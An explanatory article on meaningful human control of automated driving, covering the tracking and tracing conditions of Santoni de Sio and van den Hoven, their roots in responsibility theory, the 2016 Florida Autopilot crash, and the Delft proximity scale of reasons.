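# Meaningful human control of automated driving: the tracking and tracing conditions

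## What meaningful human control means and why it was applied to cars

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that act without step-by-step human direction. A system meets it when people have enough control over what the system does to remain morally responsible for the results. Campaigners first demanded it for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once launched. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, gave the standard two conditions. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires that its behaviour lead back to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for what it does. The two philosophers suggested that the same account would suit self-driving cars, and a group at Delft developed it for road traffic.

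### The phrase in the weapons debate

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British policy towards autonomous weapons by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. Article 36 wanted anyone who plans or carries out an attack to have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for choosing the target and the weapon's effects. It also wanted a person to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack to be accountable for the outcome.

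In May 2014 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first talks on autonomous weapons, and meaningful human control became a major theme. Many who pressed for it also wanted to ban autonomous weapons, which they thought were unlikely to meet this requirement.

There was no agreement on what meaningful human control required. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre thought this standard unworkable, because soldiers have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and a stone cannot be called back once launched. If hardly any weapon in history has been under meaningful human control, the phrase does not describe what is new about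 autonomy. The states later endorsed a guiding principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that international consensus goes no further.

The word "meaningful" was meant to require more than "a human in the loop", which is a person somewhere in the chain of steps that ends in a shot. Horowitz and Scharre show why having a human in the loop is too weak a requirement with an example they credit to the philosopher Peter Asaro. Someone sits in a room with a light bulb and a button, under instructions to press the button whenever the bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. This person is in the loop, since nothing fires without them, but they know nothing about the target or the consequences, so they have no basis for deciding not to press.

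The primer also describes defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, which at least 30 countries have. These systems can fire without a button press for each target, because an attack may leave a human too little time to respond. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, watch it work and can switch it off. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as human control, so how directly a person is involved in firing is a poor guide to whether people have control. On their definition, operators must make informed and conscious decisions, they must know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use.

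*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses the light-bulb example and adds a less obvious failing. A person may intentionally make a real difference to what happens yet still lack the right kind of control, because they cannot respond properly in the circumstances or have no accurate idea of what the machine can do. This is closer to the situation a driver might be in than the example of the person at the button.

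### Responsibility gaps

The worry behind meaningful human control is that harm will occur and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias made the argument about machine learning in 2004, and Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) summarise it in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. We can fairly blame people for a bad event only if they had some power to predict and control it. The people who build and use machines that learn can find them very difficult to predict and control. So there may be harms for which nobody deserves blame, even though people made the machine and switched it on. Robert Sparrow raised the same worry in 2007 about autonomous weapons that learn.

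Responsibility gaps can arise even when a system does not learn. Horowitz and Scharre's real-world example is the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots in 2003, early in the Iraq War. Later writers have pointed to the opacity and complexity of AI systems in general as a source of these gaps.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the debate has treated responsibility as one thing when it is at least four, any of which can go missing:

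- A gap in culpability means that no one is blameworthy for the harm.
- A gap in moral accountability opens when people who are part of a system cannot understand its behaviour or explain it to others. A driver who has no idea why the car swerved, and so can tell the injured cyclist nothing, would be a case.
- A gap in public accountability is the same inability in public officials, who owe an explanation to some forum such as a parliament for systems in their charge.
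- A gap in active responsibility opens when people are unable to meet their obligations concerning the system's behaviour, for instance a duty to keep watch over it.

Culpability and accountability come up after something has gone wrong, while active responsibility concerns what people do beforehand. Someone who does not know that preventing an accident is their job, or lacks the means to do it, is less likely to prevent it. The Delft researchers therefore treat responsibility gaps as a safety problem as well as a problem of justice.

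Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also list varied causes of responsibility gaps, including the number of people involved in any large technical system, the opacity of algorithms, the gradual privatisation of public functions, and engineers' unawareness of their new duties. They therefore doubt that any single remedy is enough, and recommend meaningful human control as a broader approach. Making AI more explainable does little to hold officials accountable if they have no forum to answer to, and giving an AI system legal personhood might settle who pays without making anyone more careful. Some philosophers doubt that AI creates responsibility gaps at all, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be split into two.

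### From weapons to cars

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend meaningful human control beyond the military because they think human control and accountability deserve protection wherever life and physical integrity are at stake. Transport accidents can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Public roads are also unstructured and unpredictable, like the surroundings that prompted the weapons standard. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe the intuition behind that standard as a worry that when autonomous systems operate in such surroundings, a human somewhere in the chain may not be enough to prevent mistakes.

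Road law already had a narrow definition of control, which works as long as somebody is steering. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, the 1949 Geneva Convention on road traffic and the 1968 Vienna Convention both define control by the possibility of one operator directly steering the vehicle.

How much steering is left depends on the type of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels.

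| SAE level | What the automation does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, and supervises the feature |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Still counts as driving; supervises constantly and steps in as needed |
| 3 | Drives, under certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
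| 4 | Drives, under certain conditions | Need not take over while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

The person in the driver's seat stops counting as the driver at automation level 3. At level 2, that person is still officially driving, even if the car does all the steering, braking and accelerating for half an hour.

The "certain conditions" in the table are the system's operational design domain, meaning the types of road, speeds, weather, light and other circumstances in which its makers intend it to work. Level 2 systems have such a domain too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on a fatal crash in Florida in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). It argues there that the domain is as important at level 2 as at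 the higher levels, because level 2 systems have more limitations. A manufacturer can enforce the domain in software, so that the automation will not start outside it, or describe the domain in the owner's manual and rely on the driver to stay within it.

Most of the Delft work concerns dual-mode vehicles, which can switch between human and automated driving. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example is a Tesla with Autopilot, a set of features that keep the car in its lane, hold a chosen speed and slow down behind other traffic. Autopilot was a level 2 system in the car that crashed in Florida.

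Supervising a car of this kind is a different task from driving one. Driving keeps people busy all the time and keeps their eyes on the road. A supervisor has to watch a machine that usually gets things right, know when it will not, and be ready to take over at any moment. Research going back to the early 1990s, which the NTSB cites, found that people monitor automation poorly and do badly at tasks that call for passive vigilance. There is also evidence that drivers do not fully understand what these systems can and cannot do. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that drivers need skills for dealing with the automation at every level up to 3, and that current driver education does not teach them.

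### The Florida crash of 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, in clear weather on a dry road. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the semitrailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) in a 65 mph zone and passed underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed the driver, a 40-year-old man who was alone in the car. The truck driver was unhurt.

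NTSB investigators reconstructed the trip from data in the car's memory, which only Tesla had the tools to read. They found no record that the automation had identified the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. Autopilot did not slow down, the collision warning did not sound and the automatic emergency brake did not engage, although all the recorded data were consistent with both safety systems being switched on. The investigators concluded that the car was not designed to recognise a truck crossing its path. None of the manufacturers that the US road safety regulator surveyed had designed their emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the crash at the start of their paper and say that the system misclassified a white truck as a piece of the sky, whereas the NTSB found only that the system did not detect the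 truck.

The trip had lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was active for 37 of them. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It sensed small turning forces on the wheel, which the weight of a hand is enough to produce. It displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel seven times and followed it with a chime six times, but never reached the second, louder chime. At that speed the software could allow between one and five minutes without hands before the first message, depending on conditions, and the longest gap between alerts with no hands detected was nearly six minutes. The driver's last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. The investigators calculated that he and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. The car's driver neither braked nor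 steered, and the investigators could not establish why he was inattentive.

Highway 27A was also outside the domain that Tesla had described. The manual restricted the steering feature to fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves only by ramps. Side roads and private driveways joined Highway 27A directly. The software did not enforce the road restriction, so drivers could still use Autopilot there.

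The NTSB determines a "probable cause" but does not assign fault or legal liability. Here it named the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor because the design permitted the driver's long disengagement and his use of the system against the manufacturer's guidance and warnings. The road safety regulator investigated separately and found no defect. The NTSB asked makers of level 2 cars to restrict the automation to the conditions it was designed for, and to find better ways of sensing whether a driver is engaged, since someone can touch a steering wheel without looking at the road. Christopher Hart, a board member, wrote separately that very few owners read the manual. He added that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role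 when the autopilot is on, but ordinary drivers may conclude from the name "Autopilot" that they can stop paying attention.

### The Delft project

Between 2017 and 2021, philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers at Delft ran a research project called "Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems". The philosophers were to define meaningful human control and its relation to moral and legal responsibility. The psychologists studied how automation affects people's abilities and motivation, and which abilities they would need to keep a car under control. The traffic engineers studied how to achieve that control in mixed traffic without losing the road system's efficiency.

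They assumed that people and institutions, never hardware or software, should ultimately control driving and be morally responsible for it, though not necessarily by operating the vehicle directly. By "the system" they meant the sociotechnical system, which includes the vehicle, its driver, the road, the traffic rules and the bodies that write them. They gave two reasons for looking beyond the driver. First, automation redistributes the demands on people instead of removing people from driving, and some of the new demands fall on designers, regulators and other road users. Second, they did not expect a quick move to level 5. For the next 10 to 15 years, they thought it more realistic to expect dual-mode cars, alongside computer-controlled pods overseen by a supervisor who might be remote. Because so many people influence what a car does, they asked what kind of control and responsibility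 each of them can keep, and what kind each should keep.

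## How the two conditions were derived from a theory of moral responsibility

When many people influence what a car does, and perhaps none of them is steering it, control has to mean something other than steering. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their idea of control from the philosophical debate about free will, which asks when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them. They extended a theory about individuals to people who act through machines, and rewrote half of it using a theory of knowledge.

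### Why a compatibilist theory

Human actions have causes, such as genes, upbringing and brain chemistry. Incompatibilists think that nobody can be morally responsible for an action that such causes fully explain. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (unrelated to the political term), believe that people have a special power to make decisions that these causes don't determine. Others, called free will sceptics, believe that nobody has this power and that nobody is ever morally responsible. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible for some of their actions even though those actions have causes.

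Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory because it allows people to remain responsible for decisions they hand to machines. If responsibility depended on a special human power, handing a decision to a machine would always remove responsibility for it, an idea that often lies behind the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. Compatibilism also avoids the sceptics' conclusion that no one is morally responsible for anything, which would leave no responsibility to protect.

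Older compatibilism was too weak to account for moral responsibility. Hobbes and Hume held that people act freely when their actions come from their own desires and not from coercion. But people with serious mental disorders also act on their desires, and they are often not responsible for what they do. Present-day compatibilists therefore look for a capacity for rational control.

The two philosophers say they take no side in the wider debate, so their account describes what control over machines would be if compatibilists are right. The paper does not refute libertarians who think that only a human choice can carry responsibility for a killing. This disagreement matters less for automated driving, because it is harder to believe that a machine wrongs anyone merely by deciding when to brake.

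### Guidance control

The two conditions derive from the theory of moral responsibility in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when the action results from that person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. They use "mechanism" to mean the kind of process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

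"Moderately reasons-responsive" has an exact meaning, which Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out before they attack it. It has two parts:

- The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral. This means that there are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism is at work, there is sufficient reason to act differently, and the person recognises that reason. These situations must also form an understandable pattern.
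- The mechanism must be at least weakly reactive to reasons. This means that there is at least one possible situation in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason.

Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. If she would have recognised a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy it, her mechanism is receptive to some degree. If $5 million would have put her off but $6 million would not, the pattern makes no sense, and she is not responsible for buying the ticket unless she can explain it.

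Reactivity needs only one situation because Fischer and Ravizza hold that it is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to all of them. The person need not be able to bring about any of these other situations, which only show what the actual mechanism is like, much as a glass can be fragile though nobody ever drops it. The theory is therefore compatible with actions having causes.

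The responsiveness requirement explains why potent drugs, brain lesions, phobias, addiction and coercive threats are familiar excuses. In these cases the person's decision-making either plays no part in the action or fails to respond to moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees good reason to go out and help someone in the street but finds it extremely difficult because of the phobia.

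Fischer and Ravizza are less lenient towards agoraphobics than the Delft authors. In *Replies* (2000), they respond to the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of Fred, who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but would run out if the house were on fire. Because his fear is strong but not irresistible, their theory holds him morally responsible for staying at home, though they would not blame him for it. The Delft authors set a stricter standard. They require a person both to recognise strong reasons and to act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require breadth only for recognising them. The stricter standard suits machines better, since a car would pass the weaker one if it braked for a cyclist in a single possible situation.

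The mechanism must also be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions have effects in the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects, and both views must be appropriately based on their evidence. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the process is random and must accept that others will hold them accountable for the result.

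This requirement excuses victims of brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and other manipulation. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a surgeon who secretly replaces the preferences of Mary, a strong supporter of abortion rights, with anti-abortion ones. Her new outlook responds to reasons, since she would support abortion rights again if she saw good reason to. But she is not responsible for actions that result from this outlook, at least until she takes responsibility for it, which might involve finding out about the surgery and accepting its result.

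### From one mind to a person and a machine

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about processes inside one person's mind or brain. To apply their theory to weapons and cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers and cognitive scientists who describe the mind as "extended", meaning that it can include things outside the head that a person uses. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for this in 1998. If the mind is extended, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue, control over action can include artefacts and engineered systems too. An autonomous system then counts as part of the decision-making mechanism through which people act, and it makes sense to ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether it is somebody's own.

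The argument does not depend on the mind extending beyond the skull. Someone who thinks the mind stops there can still accept that a driver who switches on lane keeping is acting by means of that system. But the mechanism must have clear boundaries, because testing whether it would have responded to a different reason involves holding it fixed while changing the circumstances, and that requires knowing what belongs to it.

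Fischer and Ravizza concede that they have no well worked-out theory of how to tell one mechanism from another, and they rely on intuitive distinctions instead. These work tolerably well for one person, since ordinary deliberation is plainly different from a choice produced by electrodes in the brain, but there is no such intuitive line for a car. In the Florida crash, Autopilot alone could not respond to the truck, but Autopilot plus a driver whose job was to watch the road could have, so the judgment about control depends on which of these counts as the mechanism. The Delft group draws the boundary around the whole sociotechnical system, which makes it even harder to say what should stay fixed, because the software, the roads and the rules all change.

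Philosophers have also tested the original theory on devices implanted in a single person. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) defends one such case as a counterexample ("akrasia" means weakness of will). If the counterexample succeeds, guidance control has trouble even when only one person and one chip are involved.

### Nozick's conditions for knowledge

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then redefine responsiveness to reasons as "tracking", a term from Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Nozick used it to define knowledge, which had traditionally been understood as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier had published counterexamples to that definition in 1963.

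Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example about tennis. You are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. While you are getting coffee, it starts to rain and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see him serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he wins. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge.

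Nozick's conditions for a person to know some proposition P are:

1. P is true.
2. The person believes P.
3. If P were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If P were true, the person would believe it.

The tennis fan's belief fails condition 3 because the fan would still have believed that Federer had won even if Federer had lost after the rain. A thermometer does track the temperature, because the mercury would stand lower if the room were colder.

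Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals. They describe what would happen if things were different. The ordinary "if... then" of logic is too weak here because it counts as true whenever its first half is false. A smoke alarm without a battery would satisfy "if there is a fire, the alarm sounds" in every house that never burns. When both conditions are read as subjunctives, condition 3 rules out false alarms and condition 4 rules out misses.

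The Delft account applies the conditionals to any method for finding something out. If a commander relies on a system to tell whether children are present at a target, the system passes the test if it would register children when they were there and would register none when they were not. The car in the Florida crash fails this test for trucks. It correctly registered no truck on an empty road, but it would also register none if a truck crossed its path.

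### The husky and the wolf

The main illustration is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It reportedly classified every new picture correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the background.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately made the real classifier bad to see whether people could detect the fault. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

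| Photograph | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Correct |
| Husky without snow | Husky | Correct |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | False alarm |
| Wolf without snow | Husky | Miss |

The two correct answers, like the tennis fan's belief, are true only by coincidence, because wolves and snow appeared together in those pictures. The classifier tracks snow, since it would answer "wolf" if there were snow and would not if there were none. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, to track wolves it would have to give the right answer for wolves and non-wolves in a great variety of possible situations, with snow and with green vegetation.

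Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed the students which parts of each picture had led to the prediction. After that, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

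The sample was small, but more than a third of these trained observers at first trusted a classifier that was tracking the wrong thing, even though the ten pictures included both kinds of error. A driver has much less evidence, because he sees mostly correct behaviour and no explanation of it.

### Tracking facts and tracking reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two requirements. The system should make people's beliefs track the relevant facts, and its behaviour should track the relevant people's moral reasons. A car that registered every cyclist could still fail the second requirement by passing each of them within a hand's breadth. Suppose a weapon holds its fire because there are children at the target. If the people there were instead young men carrying explosives, the commander might have reason to attack, and the system should be able to change its behaviour accordingly.

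Whether people's beliefs track the facts depends partly on what they already know. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told. Similarly, an assistance feature could be under meaningful human control with one driver but not with another, depending on what each knows about it.

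The two conditions require the machine to behave in line with the moral and legal reasons that matter where people use it, but not to understand morality. An automated car can behave this way without any idea of why running people over is wrong.

Read strictly, Nozick's conditionals allow no errors, but probabilistic systems make them. The Delft authors reply that such systems can still qualify if people set a reasonable threshold for how reliably the system must respond, given its purpose. They give no figure for this threshold, which should vary with the setting. For example, a service robot in a hospital should be more responsive to signs of distress than one in a shop.

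### The wording of the two conditions

The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances", and people must be able to demonstrate and verify that it does. This applies however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the effects. Nobody has to approve each of the machine's actions, though writers on weapons disagree about this. Demonstrating responsiveness matters because a system's correct answers may not show what it is tracking, as happened with the husky classifier.

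The tracing condition says that the system's actions should be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must meet two requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

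The tracing condition has two requirements, which the same person has to meet at the same time. It adapts Fischer and Ravizza's demand that the mechanism be the agent's own, but its name comes from another part of their theory. There, "tracing" covers people who lack control when they act but are responsible for losing it, such as a driver who chose to get drunk.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present each condition as necessary for meaningful human control. A system that fails tracking is like a person acting under a potent drug or a phobia, because a human mind causes the behaviour but does not rationally control it. A system that fails tracing is like a brainwashed person, who responds to someone else's reasons. They do not say outright that the two conditions are jointly sufficient, but they treat them that way when they judge particular cases.

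### A deliberate unlawful attack

The Delft authors consider meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. In their example, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They argue that both conditions hold. The tracking condition is met because the weapon responds to her reasons and to the features of its surroundings that she wants it to respond to, even though it ignores many morally important ones. The tracing condition is met because she understands the weapon and her responsibility for using it. The attack is a deliberate crime for which she is clearly culpable, so there is no responsibility gap. They add in a footnote that meaningful human control in itself offers no safeguard against "evil human controllers".

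This verdict makes sense for a standard meant to keep people answerable. It is harder to reconcile with the wording of the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the *moral* reasons *relevant in the circumstances*. The safety of civilians is surely such a reason, and the weapon cannot respond to it. The verdict holds only if the commander's reasons count as the relevant ones, even though they are bad.

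In driving, they favour the law over the user. They say an automated car should always comply with all the traffic rules, and sometimes with unwritten conventions, but possibly not with one driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of them. By that standard, a car that its owner has set to speed through a town is not tracking the relevant reasons, even though the owner is as culpable as the commander. The laws of armed conflict bind the commander roughly as traffic law binds the driver, so the two verdicts need a justification that the paper does not give.

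The authors say that whose reasons count depends on the case, and that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it. But if the user's reasons count, almost any weapon that does what its user wants satisfies the condition, whereas if the law's reasons count, the commander lacks meaningful control over a weapon that did exactly what she intended.

### Can strangers share a mechanism?

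In guidance control, the person responsible for an action is also the person whose decision-making responded to reasons. The Delft conditions allow these to be different people. A car may satisfy tracking because it follows the reasons of legislators, and tracing because an engineer at the manufacturer understands it and accepts that others may blame her. The engineer is then responsible for a system that responds to other people's reasons. This is uncomfortably close to the case of the brainwashed person, which is the Delft account's own example of a failure of tracing.

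One possible reply is that the engineer, unlike the victim of brainwashing, knows what is going on and has accepted it. The coin toss supports this reply, because it shows that people can own a process outside their heads. Fischer and Ravizza also say that people need not know everything about a mechanism's origins or inner workings, and that they can take responsibility for an implanted mechanism later. So a person can come to own a mechanism that strangers built. A driver who has learned what lane keeping cannot do, and then switches it on, seems to have made it their own in this way.

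Drivers are not always so well informed. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, scientists secretly implant a strong urge to be violent in Judith, a peaceful woman, and she attacks a friend. She can respond to some reasons, since she would have resisted the urge if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. But Fischer and Ravizza do not hold her responsible, because the urge is not her own. If a car brakes differently after a software update that nobody mentioned to the driver, his position is closer to Judith's than to the coin tosser's.

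Ownership also depends on how people see themselves, which Fischer and Ravizza admit is one of the most contentious parts of their theory. Mele put to them the case of Phil, who has sincerely concluded that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Their theory implies that Phil is not responsible for what he does. It would likewise excuse any car engineer who had sincerely persuaded himself that only drivers are responsible for crashes. The 2018 wording of the tracing condition avoids that result because it requires only that the engineer be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame him.

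However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven depart from that wording later in the paper, where they say that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control when its programmers know its limits but "do not feel responsible" for its use. This makes control depend on what people actually feel rather than on what they could understand. A manufacturer satisfies the first version of the condition if one of its engineers could grasp their responsibility, whereas the second requires that somebody has grasped it. The second version is much harder to check but probably more useful for preventing accidents.

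Fischer and Ravizza do not explain how several people could own one mechanism together, and the Delft account does not add an explanation. The tracing condition requires only that at least one person understand the system and be answerable for it. This may well be a good requirement, but it is drawn by analogy with guidance control and does not follow from it.

### What changes when Nozick's conditionals replace moderate responsiveness

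Fischer and Ravizza distinguish recognising a reason from acting on it. Nozick's conditionals concern belief, so they cover only recognition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this by also requiring the system to implement people's reasons, but they use the word "responsive" for both recognising and acting. The distinction matters for automated cars because failing to detect a pedestrian is a different fault from detecting her and not braking, and different people may be responsible for each.

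The requirement of an understandable pattern also disappears. Suppose that two automated cars each miss one obstacle in a thousand. The first misses obstacles only in dense fog, while the second misses them in circumstances nobody can identify. A reliability threshold treats the two cars alike, even though a driver can learn to watch the first more closely in fog but cannot learn when to watch the second. The second car's failures have no understandable pattern, like the choices of the ticket buyer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. The original theory would have served drivers better here because it requires such a pattern.

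The conditionals are an improvement in another respect. Todd and Tognazzini describe Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably cannot recognise this about yours. His mechanism seems moderately responsive, because he recognises a wide range of reasons and Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfection. But it seems unfair to hold him responsible when he could not recognise the reason that actually applied.

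Fischer and Ravizza could say that Tony's pattern is not understandable. But then he would not be responsible for slapping anyone else either, although he knows that their pain counts. Todd and Tognazzini do not think the case is decisive against the theory. One repair they consider is to require that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present.

Autopilot had such a blind spot for crossing trucks. A test of its general responsiveness to obstacles might not have revealed the problem, but a Nozick conditional about a particular fact does, because "if a truck were crossing, the system would register it" was false of Autopilot. Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any, is also implausible for machines, since a car that can brake for the vehicle in front may be unable to brake for one coming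 from the side.

The threshold for probabilistic systems can bring Tony's problem back. Under the first Delft design guideline, a system should track the relevant reasons on a sufficient number of occasions. If those occasions are counted across all reasons, a car with one fatal blind spot can still reach the threshold. To avoid this, the threshold would have to apply to each important reason separately, which the 2018 paper does not require.

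## Tracking: ordering the reasons a car should respond to

A threshold for each important reason is useful only if designers know which reasons matter and how they relate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left both questions open. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (online 2019, print 2020) worry that designers will choose reasons arbitrarily if they have only a vague idea of "relevance" to guide them. They therefore propose a way to order reasons that combines a model of driving from traffic psychology with the philosophy of intention.

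### Michon's three levels of driving

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the driver's job into three levels. At the strategic level, drivers plan the trip, for instance by choosing a route. At the tactical level, they carry out manoeuvres such as overtaking or turning at a junction. At the operational level, they steer, brake and accelerate. Decisions at a higher level constrain those below. For example, a driver who has decided to leave the motorway at the next exit has to change lanes, which requires steering.

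Michon was describing tasks, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio admit that it is unclear how far his levels amount to a general notion of control. They use his model to define one. On their definition, a vehicle is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations, and the person loses control once it responds to none of these. This describes partial automation well, since the car can steer and brake while the driver still plans the trip.

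They think it requires too little of a car, however. A person would count as being in control even if the car responded only to a very general plan, such as the destination. That person would hold "very loose reins", because they neither understand nor control the process that carries out their plan, and the car may do things they would never have chosen. The notion also applies equally to software and people. Software that steers a car has operational control of it, as a driver would, but nobody can hold software responsible for a crash. Anyone who treats the two alike may overlook a responsibility gap.

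Tracking is more demanding because it concerns all the relevant human reasons, and only human reasons. A car that reaches the right address by driving dangerously does not satisfy it. The relevant reasons include those of people other than the driver. Traffic lights, signs and rules reflect the intentions of the people who designed them, so a car that stops at a red light is responding to human reasons even if nobody inside it wants to stop.

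### Intentions, plans and norms

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take their ordering of reasons from the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something intentionally. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three kinds of intention. Someone can open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything yet. An intention can therefore coincide with an action, accompany it or come long before it. Anscombe also held that we need the concept of intention mainly to make sense of what people do, and that physical explanations are better at identifying causes.

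Her second point is useful to the Delft account because lawmakers' reasons can help to explain why a particular car brakes, even though lawmakers do not directly cause it to brake. But control requires more than an explanation. After any uneventful trip, someone could explain the car's behaviour by the driver's wish to survive, whether or not the car would have protected him in an emergency. Tracking also requires the car's behaviour to change when the reasons do.

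Michael Bratman extended Anscombe's project to plans. Alfred Mele calls intentions for the present moment "proximal" and intentions for later "distal". According to Bratman, distal intentions usually belong to larger plans, which help people coordinate their activities over time and with those of others. Distal intentions can control behaviour, resist reconsideration to some extent, and lead people to form other intentions consistent with them. Someone who plans to be home by six will normally turn down a drink at half past five.

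Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are also reasons for action, since they structure people's intentions much as plans do. Donald Davidson's "accordion effect" is the idea that people can truthfully describe one action more narrowly or more broadly. When a car steers right, the driver may want to steer right, leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day, and each of these aims explains the same movement.

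### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this structure to systems made up of people and machines. Their proximity scale orders reasons by how closely each one influences the system's behaviour. They use "reasons" broadly, to include intentions, plans, goals and norms, although many philosophers distinguish the motives people act on from the facts that count in favour of acting. Michon's operational tasks correspond to proximal intentions and his strategic tasks to distal ones. His model leaves out norms and values because he considered only the individual driver.

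| Position on the scale | Example | Typical holder | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most distal: norms and values | Obey traffic law; help accident victims | Government, society | None |
| Distal: plans | Get home safely | Driver | Strategic |
| Intermediate: manoeuvres | Take the next exit | Driver | Tactical |
| Most proximal: intentions of the moment | Brake; steer right | Driver | Operational |

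The scale is continuous and only the relative position of reasons matters, so a designer could divide it into more or fewer rows. The holders listed are typical, not fixed, and can include designers, policymakers, companies and states. Identifying them lets a designer ask who could control a given behaviour and what the car would need to be under that holder's control.

Proximity depends on time and complexity. A proximal reason comes shortly before the behaviour, explains it in detail and usually cannot be broken down. A distal reason is made up of simpler ones. For example, the plan to go home includes taking a certain road, which includes braking, turning at the crossroads and accelerating again. Distal reasons influence the system's behaviour only through more proximal ones. Santoni de Sio and colleagues later described distal reasons as further away in space as well as in time.

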